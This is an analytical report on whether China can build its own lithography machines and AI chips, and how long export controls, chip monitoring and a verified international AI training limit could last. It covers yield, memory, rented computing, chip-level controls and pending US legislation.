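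CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to match the best American laboratories. Huawei's output looks more significant on that measure. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest known, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. A full year of Huawei's planned output, gathered in one place, would provide 70% to 85% as much.

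In practice, Huawei sells to many customers, who would have to make all the chips work together. Blablová and Rahman describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, which is one reason Chinese companies prefer Nvidia chips for training. CSIS also expects that training one leading model could require millions of chips by 2030, in which case concentrating the national supply would no longer be enough.

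### Yield, memory and packaging

The American Enterprise Institute names three bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips: making the logic dies that do the calculations, making memory, and packaging the two together. It considers logic the hardest to replicate, which is reasonable in the long run because better logic dies eventually require EUV. But by the institute's own calculations, China appears to have more than enough immersion machines to meet Huawei's present target, so something else must be holding output down.

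Low yield is one likely cause of the output gap. Blablová and Rahman report yields below 50% for SMIC's 7 nm process, compared with 90% at TSMC. Raising yield from 40% to 60%, Huawei's reported goal, would increase output by half with the same number of machines.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data, is another constraint. Each Ascend 910C needs 128 gigabytes, so 800,000 of them would need about 100 million gigabytes. American export controls restrict HBM sales to China, and Chinese memory makers have much less experience making it than the leading foreign suppliers. A logic die cannot become an AI chip without memory, so extra lithography capacity would be of little use while memory was short.

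Memory is also a growing problem outside China. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount and speed of memory on Nvidia's chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as often as computing speed did. Europe 2031 projects that HBM and packaging will keep the world's AI chip production well below what its EUV machines would allow.

Blablová and Rahman, the American Enterprise Institute and Europe 2031 all identify memory as a constraint, but none calculates how many AI chips China's own memory supply could support. The case that yield and memory are tighter limits than lithography machines therefore depends mainly on the calculation that the machines are plentiful. That case applies to chips of roughly the 7 nm class at Huawei's current volumes, and would weaken if Huawei tried to make tens of millions of dies a year or if SMIC moved more production to 5 nm, where each wafer needs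 more exposures.

The bottlenecks are also connected, because memory makers need lithography machines too. In early 2026, memory makers accounted for 40% of ASML's order backlog by value. If a Chinese EUV fleet were divided the same way, about 62 of the 103 equivalent machines in the worked example would make logic chips.

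## How long each form of chip-based governance can last

A Chinese lithography industry would undermine some purposes of chip controls much sooner than others. Chip controls could keep China's total computing power below America's for years after China's first EUV machines, because a small fleet of machines would add little compared with a large one. Verification of a worldwide limit on AI training could fail much sooner, because a few hundred unrecorded chips are enough to violate the limit.

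*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply hardware, whereas anyone can copy software. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. And a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them. If China made its own lithography machines, foreign governments could no longer stop it from having advanced chips. Inspectors could still count those chips, but only if China let them in.

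The dates in this table assume that China develops EUV at ASML's pace.

| Aim | When Chinese lithography would defeat it | What could defeat it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a rival's total computing power lower | Well into the 2040s | Smuggling and rented computing on a large scale |
| Denying a rival the best chips | Not before 2037–2039, and later if the leaders keep improving | A political decision to sell |
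| Watching large training runs through chip suppliers | Already weak inside China; elsewhere, once China exports AI chips in quantity | Cheaper training, or training spread over many sites |
| Verifying an international limit or halt | As soon as a fab makes AI chips without inspectors | Chips that already exist |

### What would defeat each aim

In the earlier fleet example, a Chinese toolmaker that starts volume deliveries in 2037 has 7% of the world's EUV capacity at the end of 2041, and one that starts in 2031 has 23%. Chinese immersion machines could add 7 nm capacity from about 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's median estimate, but these older chips need more memory and electricity for the same computing.

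A smaller total delays a rival without stopping it, because training methods keep improving. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor e each year, and the follower's computing power grows by a factor g. The follower then reaches the leader's present capability after

delay in years = ln(R) / ln(e × g)

where R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. The historical value of e is about 3. Five American companies together hold about 14 times as much AI computing power as China. If China's computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, in line with the world's current growth, the delay is about 1.4 years. If growth falls to 1.25-fold, it is two years. With 23% of the world's computing power against 77% for everyone else, China would still be 11 months behind at the slower growth rate.

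The formula assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to their largest training run and learn of better methods at the same time. It probably overstates the delay. According to a draft treaty discussed below, the best Chinese company was only about six months behind the American leaders in 2025. By then Chinese companies had rented chips abroad and learned from published work, and a government can concentrate its chips in one laboratory.

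Denying China the best chips could last longer than keeping its total computing power lower, because the best chips keep improving. A Chinese EUV fab that opened in 2037 would make chips of the class that TSMC began producing in 2020. But how long the policy lasts also depends on politics in Washington. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough supply, and the chips must pass third-party testing in the United States. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain off limits.

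Chip suppliers and cloud companies can tell governments who holds large clusters, and their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

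Foreign suppliers have no such records for a Chinese cluster built from Huawei chips. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would nearly fill one of the largest American data centres, so monitoring China's training runs through suppliers' records is already failing, years before China has an EUV machine. Other governments would have to rely on spies, electricity use and satellite measurements of heat. Electricity use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no study of how often this method gives false alarms. CSIS suggests that China could hide clusters at aluminium smelters or near large hydroelectric dams, and that the United States might learn of a major advance one to two years late. Suppliers' records would remain useful in other countries until Chinese companies exported AI chips in quantity, which is unlikely while demand at home exceeds supply.

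Verifying an international limit is the most fragile aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

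An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take four years to reach 10^24 operations, while 800 would take about a month. Matching those 800 would take roughly 1,300 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or one in 600 of the chips the company aims to make in 2026. Under the earlier yield assumptions, SMIC would need about 70 wafers to produce them, which would occupy a single immersion machine for less than three days. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

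A treaty would still be possible if China made its own lithography machines. China would be a founding member, and inspectors could work in its fabs as well as in Taiwan's. Advanced fabs are easy to find, and the world had fewer than two dozen for chips below 14 nm in 2023. But domestic machines would remove an independent check, because only Chinese records would show how many there were, whereas ASML can say how many EUV machines exist and where they are.

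Domestic machines would also make it easier to leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild AI infrastructure if the world had scrapped its chips and the supply chain behind them. Their draft treaty keeps both, so a country could break out much faster. A country that depended on foreign machines would at least lose access to spare parts and new chips when it left, while one with its own lithography industry could keep producing chips.

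### Smuggling, rented computing and cheaper training

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told American senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). There is no reliable count of smuggled chips, and CSIS left them out of its Chinese total because it could not quantify them. A 2025 assessment that Ansari quotes calls diversion "relatively small and insignificant". The largest leak with a published estimate is TSMC's supply of Ascend dies to companies acting for Huawei, reportedly enough for at least a million Ascend 910Cs, which is more than Huawei plans to make in 2026.

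A Chinese company can also rent chips that it cannot import. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This led to a dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwell chips without the necessary licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they operated, under a requirement that predated the Diffusion Rule.

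That guidance covered chips for Chinese companies. A separate rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips that other companies own and rent to them. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said it wanted protections on remote access to match those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
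- Computing power becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That equals about 760 H100s.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for some American companies.

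The threshold is low compared with the clusters of the leading laboratories, but a cluster of that size could still train a capable model. At half speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in three months, three times the limit in MIRI's draft. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, the same 760 chips could now train a model of that capability in about two weeks. The rule could therefore do more to slow the largest Chinese training runs than to prevent medium-sized ones. The rule also depends on what exporters know, and a company might rent just under the threshold from each of several data centres that don't share work.

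More efficient training weakens some aims far more than others. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. Anyone watching for dangerous capabilities would have to track ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. The trend may slow long before then, though a single invention can also bring faster gains. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

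Better methods help American companies too, so they don't by themselves close a gap in computing power, but they do help a follower that has too few good chips. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) point to the Chinese company Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia H20s, chips that American rules then allowed into China. They conclude that gains from better methods have eroded the advantage the controls created.

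Developers can also avoid rules based on the size of a training run. They can train a large model privately and use its answers to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. They can also adapt an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. Or they can spread training across sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Leading models are far larger, and Ansari reports that it is unclear whether the method can keep up.

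### Controls built into the chips

Some proposals would put the controls inside the chip, so that they still work after the chip is sold. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates how ready each is for use. Cloud records, export licences and physical inspections are available now. The mechanisms that would help a treaty most, such as counting a chip's operations or proving how a model was trained, still need research.

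Location checks are the closest to deployment. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Using several servers narrows down the position. By one estimate, a system with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia announced in late 2026 that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to run software that can track processors for US government audits.

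Counting operations is harder. One design puts about 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks essential logic until the owner gets a new licence. Each circuit would need at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of those on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to supervise everything that enters and leaves the chip. A cheaper option is to use the performance counters that H100s already have, but owners can access these through the chip's own software. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists.

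Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects the opportunity to end between about 2032 and 2036, as training spreads across more sites and chipmaking spreads to more countries. The programme would probably have time if lithography were the only constraint, since Chinese EUV would arrive in 2037 at the earliest if it developed at ASML's pace. A delay of two or three years would use up most of that margin.

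Some old chips would remain in use after those four years. Chips without the mechanism would make up about 4% of the world's AI computing power if that power grew 2.2-fold a year, and 41% if it grew 1.25-fold. Either share would matter little for keeping the leader ahead, but even 4% would be too much for a treaty. CSIS projected that the United States and China would have about 19 million AI chips at the end of 2025. If each ran at the speed of an H100, one in 24,000 of them would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit in a month.

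Domestic Chinese chips would have no built-in controls unless Beijing agreed to them. SMIC already makes these chips on ASML's lithography machines, so they don't depend on Chinese ones. The controls would therefore work mainly on exported Nvidia chips, and would give Chinese buyers another reason to avoid those chips. Many countries would also object to a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

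Ansari argues that the controls need not be perfect. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but altering thousands would cost too much. The more serious danger is that a state might corrupt the design or the factory and so weaken every chip at once. Under a treaty, the aim would be to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections.

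### Do controls speed up the entrant?

ASML argues that selling China older lithography machines can delay a Chinese competitor. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese fabs that can buy machines some generations behind the newest will stay behind and have little reason to risk money on an untested domestic machine. If they can't, he argues, they will all become customers for ASML's future rival. ASML sells heavily to China, so it would profit directly from this policy.

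Some independent work also suggests that export controls can backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues (2026) in which very strict controls speed up innovation in the rival country, while very loose ones allow constant evasion. The best policy in the model lies between the two, with enforcement that exporters can afford. The model shows how controls could backfire, but not whether current ones are strict enough to do so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers learn to do more with fewer chips. That argument is about AI models, so it is weak evidence on whether China will build lithography machines faster.

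The main reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of October 2022. It set up SMEE in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch government held back EUV machines. On this view, the controls delayed China but changed few of its plans.

Both arguments are partly right. The Chinese government had the goal, but Chinese fabs had no reason to share it while they could buy better machines abroad. After 2022 they turned to domestic suppliers, so the controls very probably sped up the progress of Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools by giving them customers.

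The evidence is weaker for lithography, where the domestic share remains much smaller. Chinese companies were still buying ASML's immersion machines in large numbers when SMIC began testing a Chinese one in 2025. These sales did not stop the domestic programme, which counts against the generation-gap argument. But fear of a future ban may have driven the programme, and neither side can show what China would have done without controls.

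Selling older machines also helps China make AI chips now. China already prints its 7 nm AI chips on immersion machines it has bought, while any delay to a Chinese rival would bring benefits only in the 2030s.

### The American bills

Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members of Congress moved in July 2026 to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing denounced the step. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of other measures often attach them to it.

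| Bill | Main provisions | Aim it serves most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restricts remote access; gives Congress 30 days to block other licences | Denying the best chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips | Watching who has the chips |
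| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and gives allies 150 days to align their rules | Keeping total computing power lower |

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) bears most directly on lithography, covering machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened an outright ban on servicing into a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to maintain restricted machines in China. Washington would still have influence over the roughly 300 immersion machines there that can be used for 7 nm chips, because they need parts and maintenance. The bill could therefore reduce China's output within a few years, long before domestic machines could replace ASML's.

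On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then called the MATCH Act too broad and said that Congress might not amend it in time for the defence bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). In that case lawmakers would take it up again in 2027. The act was not law as of 8 December.

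Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's objections to the US bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on Politico's reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. IO+ reported that Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December. Since 2019, the US has relied on the Dutch government to refuse export licences, so a law that damaged that cooperation could weaken the controls it was meant to tighten.

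### Lithography dates beside AI forecasts

Controls that last until 2037 are enough if the most important developments in AI come before then. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think such systems could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Those forecasts date from 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since, so the earlier dates deserve at least as much weight as the later ones.

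| If the decisive years begin in | Chinese lithography at ASML's pace | Controls that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A few dozen immersion machines; an EUV prototype that may have made test chips | Smuggling, rented computing, memory, and servicing of ASML's machines |
| 2033 | Immersion machines close to 7 nm at scale; EUV roughly where ASML was in 2014 | The same, plus parts for Chinese machines |
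| The 2040s | EUV in volume production, with a growing fleet | Inspection of Chinese fabs, if China agrees |

If the decisive years begin in 2028, it hardly matters whether Chinese EUV reaches volume production in 2037 or 2044. Even a programme moving twice as fast as ASML's would reach volume production only in 2031 or 2032, and would then need years to build a fleet of machines. China's computing power in 2028 will depend on the chips it can buy, rent or smuggle, and on what SMIC can make with the machines it already has.

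Whether controls backfire, which is disputed, also depends on these dates. If strict controls brought Chinese EUV forward from 2044 to 2037, the United States would have a larger lead now but lose up to seven years of it after 2037. That would be worthwhile if the AI competition is decided by the early 2030s, but not if progress takes decades.

An international halt would make late dates for Chinese lithography important again, because it would deliberately postpone the decisive years. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. By the late 2030s, the members of a halt that began in 2028 would have to verify the output of Chinese fabs that no longer needed ASML. They would probably find it easier to agree on inspections while China still depended on foreign machines, because other members could offer China access to those machines in return.
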